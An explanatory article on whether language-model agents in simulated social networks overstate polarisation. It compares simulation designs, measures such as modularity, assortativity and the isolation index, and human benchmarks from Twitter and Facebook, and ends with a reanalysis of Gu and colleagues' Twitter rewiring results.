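# Do language-model agents exaggerate polarisation and echo chambers in simulated social networks?

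## How do language-model agents simulate a social network, and how is division in it measured?

A generative social simulation is a computer model of a society whose members are language-model agents. Each agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) prompted to act as one user of a social network, reading and writing posts and following or unfollowing other users. Researchers use these simulations mostly to study polarisation and echo chambers, which are groups whose members have ties mainly to people who share their opinion. They also use them to test remedies. For example, in *Decoding Echo Chambers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed agents with extreme views a post from the other side, or a reminder that most issues have more than two sides, and checked whether opinions became more moderate.

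A test like that is informative about people only if the simulated network divides roughly as a human one would. Some simulations are more divided than the human networks they copy, and others are less so. The results differ partly because of the agents and partly because "divided" can refer to several quantities that don't rise and fall together.

### One cycle of a simulation

Each agent starts with a persona, which is text that defines who it is. *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues, 2024) used very short personas, such as "You are a Woman, Asian, age 54, Hindu, Independent." Wang and colleagues gave each agent an age, a gender, an education level, a set of personality traits and a starting belief between -2 and 2. Researchers can also replace the description with a real user's history, typically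 the ten most recent posts, as *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation* (Gu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did with Twitter users.

The agent then sees a feed. In Gu and colleagues' design, the program picks a user at random and shows it a limited set of posts from its connections or from a recommender. Wang and colleagues showed each agent only the neighbours whose beliefs were within two points of its own, to imitate how platforms recommend agreeable content. The designer therefore makes a choice that can affect division before the agents write anything.

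The agent then often writes a post, though some designs let it choose from several actions. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a random subset of 100 agents becomes active each round, and each active agent reads its neighbours' recent posts and then posts, reposts, replies or does nothing.

Each agent's opinion is then updated, which requires turning text into a number. Wang and colleagues had each agent summarise the day's conversations, merge the summary into a longer-term memory, and then state its opinion and a new belief value. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, avoided self-ratings because language models drift towards the middle of any rating scale. They instead trained a separate text scorer to assign each agent's statement a value from -1 to 1. On 120 texts held back from training, its scores correlated at 0.82 with the graded target.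 Under both methods, the reported opinion is a measurement of generated text and includes measurement error.

Last, the agent keeps or drops ties; dropping one tie and forming another is called rewiring. Gu and colleagues had the language model compare two users' recent posts and judge how compatible they are. Lower compatibility makes an unfollow more likely. Jiang and colleagues instead used a fixed rule that, after every round, connects each of their 50 agents to the five others whose stated opinions are closest to its original stance. Wang and colleagues allowed no rewiring. The cycle then repeats, for 30 simulated days in Wang and colleagues' runs and 2,000 steps in Gu and colleagues'.

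*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) splits a simulation into five parts: the environment (the network), the observation (the feed), the agent (including its memory), the engine (the schedule of rounds) and the evaluation (the measures). The language model is only in the agent. Any of the other four parts could also produce much of the division, so a divided result is weak evidence about language models until someone has varied them.

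### The older alternative: opinions as numbers

Equation-based models of opinion are decades older. In these an opinion is a number, and a fixed formula decides how it changes. The simplest is the averaging rule that Morris DeGroot published in 1974:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion at time t, and w_ij is the weight person i gives to person j's opinion, with each person's weights adding up to 1. Someone at 0 who gives equal weight to themselves and to two friends at 0.6 and 0.9 moves to 0.5. Under mild conditions, repeated averaging brings the whole network to consensus. Because every new opinion is an average of old ones, nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme person at the start.

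Real disagreements often last, so later models added ways to keep opinions from converging. In the bounded-confidence model, people are influenced only by those whose opinions are close enough to their own. If the gap between i and j is at most a threshold ε, i moves a fraction μ of the way towards j; otherwise i doesn't move. With ε = 0.7 and μ = 0.2, the person at 0 moves to 0.12 after meeting the friend at 0.6, but doesn't move after meeting the friend at 0.9. Camps further apart than ε stop influencing each other, so the split becomes permanent even though no one is hostile.

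The Friedkin–Johnsen model instead ties each person to a fixed original stance. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the new opinion is (neighbours' average + ρ × original stance) / (1 + ρ), where ρ is the person's stubbornness. They drew ρ between 0.3 and 0.7, so the original stance carries between 23% and 41% of the weight.

Gu and colleagues write numerical and language-model simulations in the same notation. In both, a user's opinion changes by the average, over neighbours, of an influence function f. In the numerical version, f is a weight times the gap between the two users' opinions. In the language-model version, f is whatever the model returns when a prompt shows it the two users' posts. The agent might move towards its neighbour, stay put, or move away, and no theorem limits how far it moves. This freedom makes language-model agents attractive, since people persuade each other with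 reasons rather than by averaging their opinions. It also means that nobody can predict from the rule alone what the population will do.

### Distance between opinions, separation of ties

Opinion polarisation is the spread of opinions towards opposed extremes, regardless of who is connected to whom. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean opinion. Three people with opinions at +1 and three at -1 have a variance of 1. If their opinions move to +0.1 and -0.1, the variance falls to 0.01.

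Structural division is how far the ties in a network separate people into groups. Suppose that while those six people were softening their views, each side unfollowed everyone on the other. Opinion polarisation would almost vanish, but structural division would be total. Conversely, people in a network with many ties between camps could become angrier and more extreme without unfollowing anyone.

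This also happens in actual runs. When Jiang and colleagues filled their network entirely with language-model agents, discussions of abortion ended with a wider spread of opinions than discussions of gun control (a variance of 0.347 against 0.261) but with less separated ties (0.194 against 0.241 on a chance-corrected version of modularity, defined below). Which topic was more polarised therefore depends on the measure.

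Some measures combine opinions and network ties. Wang and colleagues report a neighbour correlation, which is the correlation between an agent's opinion and the average opinion of its neighbours, and a global disagreement score, which is half the average squared gap between agents and their neighbours. Both can change even when the ties stay fixed. On a small-world network (tight local clusters with a few long-range links), their Friedkin–Johnsen run lowered the variance of opinions by 0.240 and raised the neighbour correlation by 0.576. In their bounded-confidence run, the variance fell by 0.219 and the correlation rose by 0.418. Both changes occur because averaging with neighbours makes neighbours more alike and also pulls all opinions inwards. Read separately, the two results would therefore lead to different conclusions, an echo chamber from the correlation and growing agreement from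 the variance.

### Modularity

The commonest measure of structural division is modularity, or Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004 in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. It takes a network that someone has already sorted into communities and asks how many more ties fall inside the communities than chance would put there. In the notation of *Finding community structure in very large networks*, lightly adapted:

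Q = (1/2m) Σ [A_ij − k_i k_j/2m] δ(c_i, c_j)

The sum runs over all pairs of people i and j. A_ij is 1 if they have a tie and 0 if not, k_i is i's number of ties, and m is the number of ties in the whole network. The term k_i k_j/2m is the expected number of ties between i and j if everyone kept their number of ties but chose partners at random. δ(c_i, c_j) is 1 if i and j belong to the same community and 0 if not, so only pairs within a community contribute to the sum.

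Two triangles of friends joined by one tie have seven ties in total. If each triangle is treated as a community, six of the seven ties fall inside a community, a share of 0.857. Each triangle has half of all the tie-ends, so if partners were random, the expected share inside would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Modularity (Q) is the difference between the two shares, 0.357. If a second tie joins a different pair of people across the triangles, six of eight ties fall inside, a share of 0.75. The expected share is still 0.5, so Q drops to 0.25.

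If we cut both bridging ties, the triangles separate completely, but Q only reaches 0.5. With k communities the expected share is at least 1/k, so Q can't exceed 1 − 1/k, and any value above 0.5 requires more than two communities. A Twitter network with a Q of 0.7 must contain at least four clusters, so it can't consist only of a camp of supporters and a camp of opponents. Language, country or hobby may account for several of the clusters.

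### Measures that start from opinions or party

Modularity ignores agents' opinions. Other measures show whether agents tend to connect with others who share a known trait, such as party. If one triangle is conservative and the other liberal, the single tie between them is the only one that crosses party lines.

Assortativity is the correlation between the traits of two people joined by a tie. It runs from -1 to 1, and for the triangles it is 0.71. For a trait with distinct categories, it is closely related to modularity, Q, which Newman and Girvan based on an earlier measure of this kind.

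The cross-group ratio, which Chang and colleagues use, divides the observed share of ties between groups by the share that random pairing would give. One tie in seven crosses between the triangles (0.143), while nine of the fifteen possible pairs would cross (0.6), so the ratio is 0.24. Values below 1 indicate homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people. There is also a same-group ratio, which rises above 1 with homophily.

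The isolation index is the average share of conservatives among conservatives' contacts minus the average share of conservatives among liberals' contacts. In the example it is 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78. Chang and colleagues also use a related score for how lopsided each user's contacts are. This score is twice the distance between 0.5 and the share of the user's followed accounts that lean left, so it ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 when all the accounts are on one side.

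| Measure | One tie between triangles | Two ties | No sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Assortativity | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cross-group ratio | 0.24 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Same-group ratio | 2.14 | 1.88 | 1 |
| Isolation index | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0 |

The second tie makes the network less divided on all five measures, but the size of the change varies. The cross-group ratio rises by 75%, while the same-group ratio falls by only 12%. A statement that agents are "20% more divided" than real users therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

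The measurement also depends on which ties are counted. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) both describe simulations of 100 agents over 15 rounds. The second paper measures assortativity on the interaction network (who engages with whom), not on the fixed network of who can see whom. The *Butterfly Effect* version freezes the agents' stances, so opinion polarisation can't change and any division that appears is in the pattern of interaction.

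### How a network with no opinions gets a high score

Unlike the triangles, real networks don't have obvious communities, so an algorithm has to search for the division that makes Q as large as possible. Newman and Girvan pointed out that such algorithms always return some division, even for a network whose ties are completely random.

Even a random network can have a high modularity score (Q). *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) considers 200 nodes with about four random ties each. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal groups puts about 8 ties inside each group. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some division typically has about 36 ties inside each group, which gives a Q of about 0.49, and a good algorithm will find something close to it. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) reports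 a common rule of thumb that values of 0.3 to 0.4 already correspond to well-defined communities, but warns against relying on it. This network would easily exceed that threshold, even though it represents no people, opinions or parties.

The effect depends mainly on how many ties each person has. *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2018) proves that in large random networks, the highest achievable Q is close to 1 when people average one tie or fewer. Above that, it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the average. *Comparing community structure identification* gives a maximum Q of 0.208 for a random network of 128 nodes and 1,024 links (16 ties each on average), which fits this pattern.

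A simulated network could look more divided than the real one simply because its agents formed fewer ties. Simulations don't always match the real network's density, which is the share of all possible ties that exist. In one of Gu and colleagues' Twitter experiments, the simulated networks were about a third less dense than the real network. If everyone has a third fewer ties, the score expected from chance rises by roughly a fifth under the square-root rule. Size has a similar effect, since the maximum Q usually grows with the number of people.

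One reasonable remedy is to hold the number of ties fixed, as *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* does by reusing the same list of ties per agent in every version of its network. The other is to subtract a baseline. Jiang and colleagues shuffled each of their networks 20 times by swapping the partners of randomly chosen pairs of ties, which leaves everyone with as many ties as before, and subtracted the average Q of the shuffled copies. In their gun-control runs with only equation-based agents, the raw Q was 0.763 and the shuffled networks averaged 0.336. Sorting by opinion could therefore explain the remaining 0.427, a little over half of the raw Q.

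The choice of algorithm adds further uncertainty. Finding the division with the highest Q is computationally infeasible for large networks, so researchers use approximate methods, such as the popular Louvain method, which both Chang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues use. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows why these methods disagree. In a network with 20 equal, sparsely linked groups, merging any two groups lowers Q by at most 0.005, and at least half a million divisions score nearly as well as the best one. I expect this to affect who is assigned to which community more than it affects the score, because the competing divisions all score about the same. But a gap of 0.01 between agents and real users is small enough that a different algorithm, or a second run of the same one, might reverse its sign.

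The cross-group ratio and assortativity mostly avoid this problem. Their groups are fixed in advance rather than found by a search that could pick out clusters that arose by chance, and random ties give values of about 1 and 0 respectively at any density. However, both measures need a reliable label for every user.

### What "amplifies" can mean

Papers in this field often report that agents amplify polarisation, but whether they do depends on what they are compared with. Wang and colleagues' small-world run allows two comparisons, neither of which is with people. The variance of the language-model agents' opinions rose by 0.584, so they ended more divided than they started. Variance fell in the two equation-based models on the same type of network, so the agents were also more divided than those models.

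Wang and colleagues take the rise as evidence for their simulation, since research on real platforms links echo chambers to growing polarisation. That research supports the direction of the change but not its size, so real users in the same position might have moved half or twice as far.

Agents *exaggerate* division only if the simulated value exceeds the value for comparable real users on the same measure. Suppose a network starts with a Q of 0.30, the agents take it to 0.40, and real users take it to 0.50. The agents have increased division but still understated it, and the signed error, simulated value minus real value, is -0.10. If the agents had reached 0.60, the signed error would be +0.10. The absolute error is 0.10 in both cases, so readers of a study that reports only absolute error can't tell whether the simulation exaggerates or understates division.

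## How divided are real users?

To calculate a signed error, a researcher needs a value for real people, and there are many to choose from. On the isolation index alone, US figures range from about 0.02 for broadcast television news audiences to 0.40 for one network of Twitter users. The right choice depends on which people the agents represent and what the ties between them stand for.

### Twitter users and family members

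The 0.40 comes from Halberstam and Knight's *Homophily, group size, and the diffusion of political information in social networks* (2016). The day before the 2012 US election, they downloaded the accounts of all 2.2 million users who followed at least one candidate for the House of Representatives. These users had roughly 90 million follow ties among them. A user counted as conservative if they followed more Republican than Democratic candidates, and as liberal if the reverse. Conservatives made up 64% of all the users, 80% of the users whom conservatives followed, and 33% of the users whom liberals followed.

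Halberstam and Knight compared their isolation index of 0.403 with the same index for news audiences and face-to-face contact, which Gentzkow and Shapiro had calculated in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011). For online news, Gentzkow and Shapiro used 2009 data on the audiences of 119 news and politics websites. For most offline ties, they used the 2006 General Social Survey, whose interviewers asked Americans how many of their relatives, neighbours and co-workers they were "pretty certain" were strongly liberal or strongly conservative. A separate survey covered the people respondents discussed politics with.

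| Ties | Isolation index | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to online news sites | 0.075 | Gentzkow and Shapiro |
| Co-workers | 0.168 | Gentzkow and Shapiro |
| Neighbours | 0.187 | Gentzkow and Shapiro |
| Twitter users' follows of media accounts | 0.241 | Halberstam and Knight |
| Family | 0.243 | Gentzkow and Shapiro |
| Trusted people | 0.303 | Gentzkow and Shapiro |
| People who discuss politics together | 0.394 | Gentzkow and Shapiro |
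| Follows among Twitter users who follow politicians | 0.403 | Halberstam and Knight |

Suppose the agents in a simulation form a network with an isolation index of 0.35. This is 0.053 below the index for Twitter users who follow politicians and 0.107 above the index for families. The family figure has a standard error of 0.044, so the second gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A researcher could therefore accurately report that the agents understate division or that they exaggerate it, depending on which group was used for comparison.

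A prompt's wording doesn't always make clear whether a simulated network should be compared with online or offline networks. Chang and colleagues asked each agent which people it would "become friends with", a phrase that could apply to a family friend or a Facebook contact, and compared the answers with both kinds of network.

The isolation index also depends on the formula. Halberstam and Knight's percentages imply an index of 0.47 (80% minus 33%), while their figures for average numbers of ties imply 0.53. They calculated the 0.403 separately for the comparison with Gentzkow and Shapiro. The offline figures also depend on the number of political categories. When Gentzkow and Shapiro used five, from very liberal to very conservative, instead of two, the figure for people who discuss politics fell from 0.394 to 0.230. I wouldn't read anything into a gap of a few hundredths between agents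 and people unless the same code produced both numbers.

### Politically engaged users and everyone else

Halberstam and Knight studied only users who followed a politician, and their network contains only the ties among those users. The median user had 9 such ties out of 48, so the isolation figure of 0.403 excludes about four-fifths of a typical user's ties. Among users who followed candidates from both parties, isolation was only 0.228. Halberstam and Knight therefore suggest that their results may be an upper bound for Twitter as a whole. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* cites Barberá and Rivero's finding that Twitter users who discuss politics tend to be male, urban and ideologically extreme.

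A broader sample shows milder division. In *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025) used names and locations to link nearly a million Twitter accounts to US voter files. For each user, they calculated the share of followed accounts that leaned towards the user's party and the share of the thousand nearest voters who belonged to it. The median Democrat had 66% co-partisans online and 71% among neighbours. For the median Republican, the figures were 51% and 57%.

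Brown and colleagues call these shares "isolation", but they aren't the isolation index. If we treat the medians as averages and assume that everyone outside a user's party belongs to the other one, the index is roughly 0.17 on Twitter (0.51 − 0.34) and 0.28 among neighbours (0.57 − 0.29). The Twitter figure is less than half of Halberstam and Knight's. Twitter is also less divided than neighbourhoods here, whereas it was more divided in the older comparison.

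Sample selection probably explains much of the difference in the Twitter results. For the offline results, Gentzkow and Shapiro used respondents' beliefs about their neighbours' ideology, while Brown and colleagues used party registration and statistically estimated the party of voters when the files didn't show it. The two sets of neighbourhood data are also about 15 years apart, so some of the gap could be real change.

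Even the broader sample is unrepresentative of the country. Democrats made up 47% of it, against 35% in a 2020 survey of the voting population. Brown and colleagues also kept only users for whom they could estimate the politics of at least ten followed accounts, which leaves out people who use Twitter for non-political interests such as football or recipes. The lists of followed accounts date from February 2023, before Twitter became X, so they are a doubtful benchmark for agents meant to behave like today's users of X or Bluesky.

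Because of these differences, the benchmark should match the people the agents represent. Agents built from real posting histories, like those of Gu and colleagues, can only represent people who post, so they should be compared with similar people. Personas drawn from national population statistics, like those of Chang and colleagues, should be compared with a group closer to the whole population. If these personas are more divided than 0.403 on follow ties, we can be fairly confident that they exaggerate division, because that figure comes from an unusually partisan group. If they score 0.30, the answer would depend on the benchmark.

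### Retweets, follows and replies

Halberstam and Knight also recorded how their users retweeted and mentioned candidates in the six weeks around the election. Conservatives accounted for 99% of retweets of Republican candidates and 9% of retweets of Democratic ones, a gap of 90 percentage points. They accounted for 77% of mentions of Republicans and 34% of mentions of Democrats, a gap of 43 points. By this measure, the same population was about twice as divided in its retweets as in its mentions.

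The likely reason is that a retweet usually signals agreement, while a mention or reply can be an attack. Halberstam and Knight cite an earlier study by Conover and colleagues that found an even sharper contrast. In 250,000 political tweets from the 2010 congressional elections, users saw disproportionately like-minded content through retweets but not through mentions. Low division in a reply network therefore doesn't prove that users get along, because the two sides may be arguing with each other.

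A simulation that measures division by who engages with whom needs to be compared with a human network that has the same mix of reposts and replies. If its agents mostly repost, their network will look more divided than a human reply network, even if they behave exactly like people.

Segregation also varies by platform. *The echo chamber effect on social media* (Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 100 million pieces of content on topics such as gun control, vaccination and abortion from Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a small network popular with the American far right. It measured homophily in the interaction networks and how far information spread mainly to like-minded users. Clusters of similar users dominated overall, but a direct comparison of news consumption found more segregation on Facebook than on Reddit. An agent network modelled on Reddit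 could therefore be less segregated than Facebook and still represent Reddit accurately.

The date of the human data matters too, though it's less clear how much. Garimella and Weber (2017), in *A Long-Term Analysis of Polarization on Twitter*, tracked 679,000 US users over eight years, looking at which political and media accounts they followed, whether they retweeted both sides, and how partisan their hashtags were. Polarisation rose by 10% to 20%, depending on the measure. But Garimella (2017), in *The Ebb and Flow of Controversial Debates on Social Media*, built daily retweet networks around controversial topics from 2011 to 2016 and found no consistent long-term trend. Division did vary from day to day, and was typically higher when more people were discussing the topic.

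These results are compatible because the first covers all the activity of a fixed set of users, while the second covers whoever joined a particular debate. The second result is the bigger problem for simulations, because human data from the week of a mass shooting may show a much more divided gun-control debate than data from a quiet month. Agents with no news to react to would be better compared with the quiet month.

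### What Facebook users see

Most of the Twitter evidence concerns ties, which only indirectly determine what people read. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, had access to what appeared in the feeds of the about 231 million US adults who used Facebook at least monthly. An internal Facebook classifier scored each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). The study counted friends, pages and groups with scores of 0.4 or below as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and the rest as neither.

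From June to September 2020, the median user got 50.4% of feed content from like-minded sources, 14.7% from sources on the other side, and the rest from sources in the middle. The feed looks more like an echo chamber if we leave out the middle sources, as Halberstam and Knight's two-group network does in effect, because roughly 77% of what is left is like-minded (50.4 out of 65.1). Political posts and news each made up only about 7% of the median user's feed.

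The average also hides a wide spread:

| Share of feed from like-minded sources | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Over 75% | 20.6% |
| 50–75% | 30.6% |
| 25–50% | 25.6% |
| Under 25% | 23.1% |

A faithful simulation has to reproduce the top row as well as the median. If every agent saw 50% like-minded content, the simulation would match the median almost perfectly but contain no echo chambers.

People who used Facebook every day differed little from users overall. On average, 53% of the content they saw came from like-minded sources, and 21.1% of them got more than 75% of their content from such sources. Daily use is common, so this doesn't test the most obsessive posters, but it suggests that high figures such as 0.403 reflect selection for political interest more than for time spent online.

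### Common, or confined to a partisan minority?

Researchers still disagree about whether echo chambers are common. *A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 129 studies and identified differences in measurement as one of the main reasons. Studies that measured homophily in digital traces, such as follows and retweets, tended to find echo chambers, while surveys tended not to. A count of studies for and against would therefore partly reflect how many used digital traces, and I don't think we could learn much from it about how many people live in an echo chamber.

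Both methods have known weaknesses. Traces usually cover a single platform and can miss opposing views that people see elsewhere. For example, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that visitors to the conservative sites rushlimbaugh.com and glennbeck.com were more likely than a typical online news reader to have visited nytimes.com. Data from the conservative sites alone would have made these visitors seem to be in a bubble. Surveys can cover a person's whole media diet but depend on memory and honesty, and people may not notice how one-sided their feeds are.

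The retweet data and the clusters that Cinelli and colleagues found on several platforms suggest that echo chambers are common. So does Facebook data showing that the median user saw over three times as much content from like-minded sources as from opposing ones. But the Facebook data also fit the view that echo chambers are confined to a minority, since about four in five users got less than 75% of their content from like-minded sources. Brown and colleagues' study supports that view too. The accounts followed by the median Republican were split almost evenly between the parties, while at the 90th percentile, more than 80% of the accounts a user followed leaned towards the user's own party. Republicans over 60 were the only demographic group that was more isolated online than in their neighbourhoods.

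Much of this disagreement is about what "echo chamber" means. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Bonchi and colleagues (2026), in *JECHO*, note that no mathematical definition is universally accepted, and propose one with three conditions. Members of the group must hold similar opinions, their average opinion must be far from that of the whole population, and the group must have few ties to outsiders relative to the ties among its members. In Halberstam and Knight's network, ties follow party, but party labels don't show whether opinions within each side are extreme or even similar, so the network could contain many echo chambers by this definition or very few.

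I read the US evidence as showing that some sorting is normal but near-total isolation is unusual. A simulation could therefore be wrong in two ways, by sorting the average agent too strongly or by making all agents as one-sided as a minority of real users are.

### What happened when Facebook showed people less of their own side

Nyhan and colleagues measured how much real opinions change when exposure does, which provides a different kind of benchmark. Their sample was 23,377 consenting users. For three months around the 2020 election, they ranked all content from like-minded sources lower in the treatment group's feeds. Such content averaged 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. Most of the replacement content came from politically neutral sources, and exposure to the other side rose only modestly. The treatment group engaged less with like-minded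 content in total, but was more likely to engage with each like-minded post it saw.

Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including ideological extremity and hostility towards the other party. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. Echo chambers may still be harmful, since attitudes formed over decades may not change after three months of a different feed, and participants could still find like-minded content elsewhere.

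It does give researchers who simulate remedies a real result to compare against. If researchers cut like-minded content by a third in a simulated Facebook and the agents' opinions moved by half a standard deviation over three simulated months, the agents would be at least four times as responsive as these users were.

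## Do agents rewiring a real Twitter network divide it more than its users did?

The most direct test of exaggeration starts with a real network. Agents take over the accounts, read the users' past posts, write new ones and rewire their ties. The researcher then compares the resulting network with the one the users produced. Chenhao Gu, Ling Luo, Zainab Razia Zaidi and Shanika Karunasekera ran this test in two studies, published in 2025 and 2026. The agents' networks had slightly higher modularity than the users' with some language models and slightly lower modularity with others. The differences are so small that changing the number of ties or the list of accounts an agent can follow could reverse them.

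### Six language models take over two Twitter debates

In the 2025 study, Gu and colleagues used two sets of English-language tweets, one about COVID-19 vaccines and one about the war in Ukraine. The vaccine tweets were labelled as for, against or neutral, and the war tweets as pro-Ukrainian, pro-Russian or neutral. The vaccine debate had entrenched camps, while pro-Ukrainian users dominated the debate about the war.

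A tie represents an interaction such as a retweet. The study kept only highly active users, because simulating everyone would have cost too much and people who rarely post interact too little. The real network is therefore a reasonable benchmark for these agents, but it doesn't represent Twitter users in general.

Gu and colleagues ran five simulations per model and averaged the results. Each simulation started from 6,000 tweets and ran for 2,000 steps. The models were ChatGPT, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2, all now several generations old.

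The language model's compatibility rating for two users, g, runs from 0 to 1 and sets the odds of dropping or adding a tie:

P(unfollow) ∝ 1 − g

P(follow) ∝ g

An agent whose compatibility is 0.9 with one contact and 0.3 with another is seven times as likely to drop the less compatible one. Some sorting by opinion is therefore built into the design. The runs can show whether the sorting is stronger than it was among the real users, but not whether agents form echo chambers on their own.

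### Small gaps in both directions

| Network | Vaccine Q | Signed error | Ukraine Q | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.7125 | – | 0.3706 | – |
| Gemma | 0.7299 | +0.0174 | 0.3802 | +0.0096 |
| Llama | 0.7257 | +0.0132 | 0.3792 | +0.0086 |
| Gemini | 0.7189 | +0.0064 | 0.3837 | +0.0131 |
| Qwen | 0.7096 | −0.0029 | 0.3800 | +0.0094 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7055 | −0.0070 | 0.3764 | +0.0058 |
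| ChatGPT | 0.6855 | −0.0270 | 0.3660 | −0.0046 |
| Equation-based model | 0.6878 | −0.0247 | 0.4137 | +0.0431 |

On vaccines, three language models exaggerated modularity and three understated it, and the average of all six matches the real value of 0.7125 to four decimal places. On Ukraine, five of the six came out too high, and the average of all six, including ChatGPT, was about 2% too high. If each model were equally likely to come out too high or too low, independently of the others, at least five of the six would be too high about 11% of the time. But the models aren't independent, because they start from the same network and follow the same prompts, so a flaw in the shared set-up would push them all the same way.

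Gu and colleagues suggest that very high values, such as those from Llama and Gemini, "may reflect overfitting to echo chamber dynamics". That would mean the models have learned an exaggerated picture of how people behave online and reproduce it. The table only weakly supports this explanation. The overshoots range from 0.9% to 3.5%, all smaller than ChatGPT's 3.8% undershoot on vaccines. Gu and colleagues describe ChatGPT as the more balanced model, and it did come closest on Ukraine, but on vaccines it was further from the real value than any other simulation, including the equation-based one.

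The ranking of models isn't stable either. Gu and colleagues also ran ChatGPT and Gemini without real data, on a network where agents began with random opinions about vaccines. ChatGPT's agents split into opposing camps, while Gemini's moved towards a mostly favourable consensus. On the real networks, however, Gemini produced the higher modularity in both debates. Both results can be true because opinions can converge while ties separate, but they make it hard to say that either model has a general tendency to produce echo chambers.

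Chance could also explain many of the gaps. The 2025 paper gives averages over five runs but not how much the runs varied. With five runs, an average differs reliably from a fixed benchmark (at the usual 95% level) only if the gap is more than about 1.24 times the standard deviation between runs. Gemma's overshoot on vaccines would meet this threshold if that standard deviation were below 0.014, and Gemini's only if it were about 0.005 or less. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* used 30 runs per condition, which lowers the multiple to 0.37.

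### Tighter cliques and shorter paths

The clearest exaggeration in the 2025 results is in the clustering coefficient, not modularity. This coefficient measures how often two people who share a contact are also tied to each other. It was 0.0393 in the real vaccine network and 0.0431 to 0.0739 in the language models' networks, which is 10% to 88% higher. In the real Ukraine network it was 0.0853. Five models' networks exceeded that by 33% to 43%, and ChatGPT's fell 19% short. The equation-based model's coefficient was too low on both topics.

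Eleven of the twelve language-model results were therefore too high, by much larger margins than for modularity. The vaccine result is more striking because those networks had fewer ties than the real one, and randomly removing ties normally makes closed triangles rarer.

Tight cliques aren't necessarily political camps, though. If the agents had pulled two camps apart, messages would need more steps to get from one to the other. But the average path between two users was shorter than in the real network for five of the six language models on vaccines and for all six on Ukraine. ChatGPT's vaccine network, for example, averaged 4.83 steps, compared with 5.14 among real users. The agents seem to have formed more small groups of mutual contacts without lengthening the average path across the network.

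### A third of the vaccine ties went missing

The real vaccine network had a density of 0.0024, while every simulated version ended at 0.0015 or 0.0016. The network lost about as many ties under the equation-based model as under the language models, so the cause is probably in the procedure they share. Having fewer ties raises the modularity expected by chance.

Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, derive an approximation for the modularity that a search algorithm will find in a random network:

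Q ≈ 0.97 √((1 − p) / (pN))

Here p is the density and N is the number of people, so pN is the average number of ties per person. The formula assumes that every pair of people is equally likely to have a tie, that there are no built-in groups, and that the best division always has five communities. It is rough for very sparse networks, and below about 0.94 ties per person it gives impossible values above 1.

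The square-root pattern is better established than the figure of 0.97. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) cites a recent proof that modularity in large random networks is almost always below 3.06 divided by the square root of the average number of ties per node.

The formula requires the number of users, which the 2025 paper doesn't give. The 2026 study kept about 1,000, which is plausible for the earlier one too. If each tie required at least one of the 6,000 starting tweets, there were at most 6,000 ties, and a density of 0.0024 then implies at most about 1,600 users, or 2,200 if ties have no direction. Direction matters because 1,000 users with 2.4 outgoing ties each have about 4.8 ties each when we count both ends.

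| Assumed network | Ties per person, real → simulated | Q from chance, real | Q from chance, simulated | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users, undirected ties | 2.4 → 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 users, directed ties | 4.8 → 3.0 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 users, directed ties | 24 → 15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

In every row, the loss of ties raises the chance score by more than Gemma's overshoot of 0.017. The score rises by about 26% regardless of the number of users, and by about 22% for models like Gemma that ended at a density of 0.0016.

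Subtracting the modularity expected by chance could even reverse the result. Assuming 1,000 users and directed ties, the real network's modularity is 0.27 above chance (0.71 − 0.44). Gemma's network, the most divided of the simulated vaccine networks, is only 0.19 above chance (0.73 − 0.54), so by this crude correction it was less divided than the real one. It would still be more divided after the correction only if the network had more than 30,000 users, far too many for 6,000 tweets.

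The correction is crude because the contributions of chance clusters and real communities to modularity aren't simply additive. McDiarmid and Skerman show that losing ties at random rarely lowers modularity much and can raise it in a sparse network, so random loss might explain the rise. But if the agents mostly dropped ties between communities, the rise would be a real increase in division. The published averages don't show which happened.

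A better baseline is a shuffled copy of each network, which Jiang and colleagues used. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Separating Polarization from Noise*, did the same for 203 Twitter retweet networks, which averaged about 4,000 users and three ties per user. In most of these networks, size and number of ties alone predicted much of the modularity score. Salloum and colleagues also judged from the tweets whether each debate was polarised, and checked how well eight network measures agreed with that judgement. Raw modularity was one of the two worst. Subtracting the shuffled network's score improved all eight measures, by 38% to 220%. Gu and colleagues report only raw modularity.

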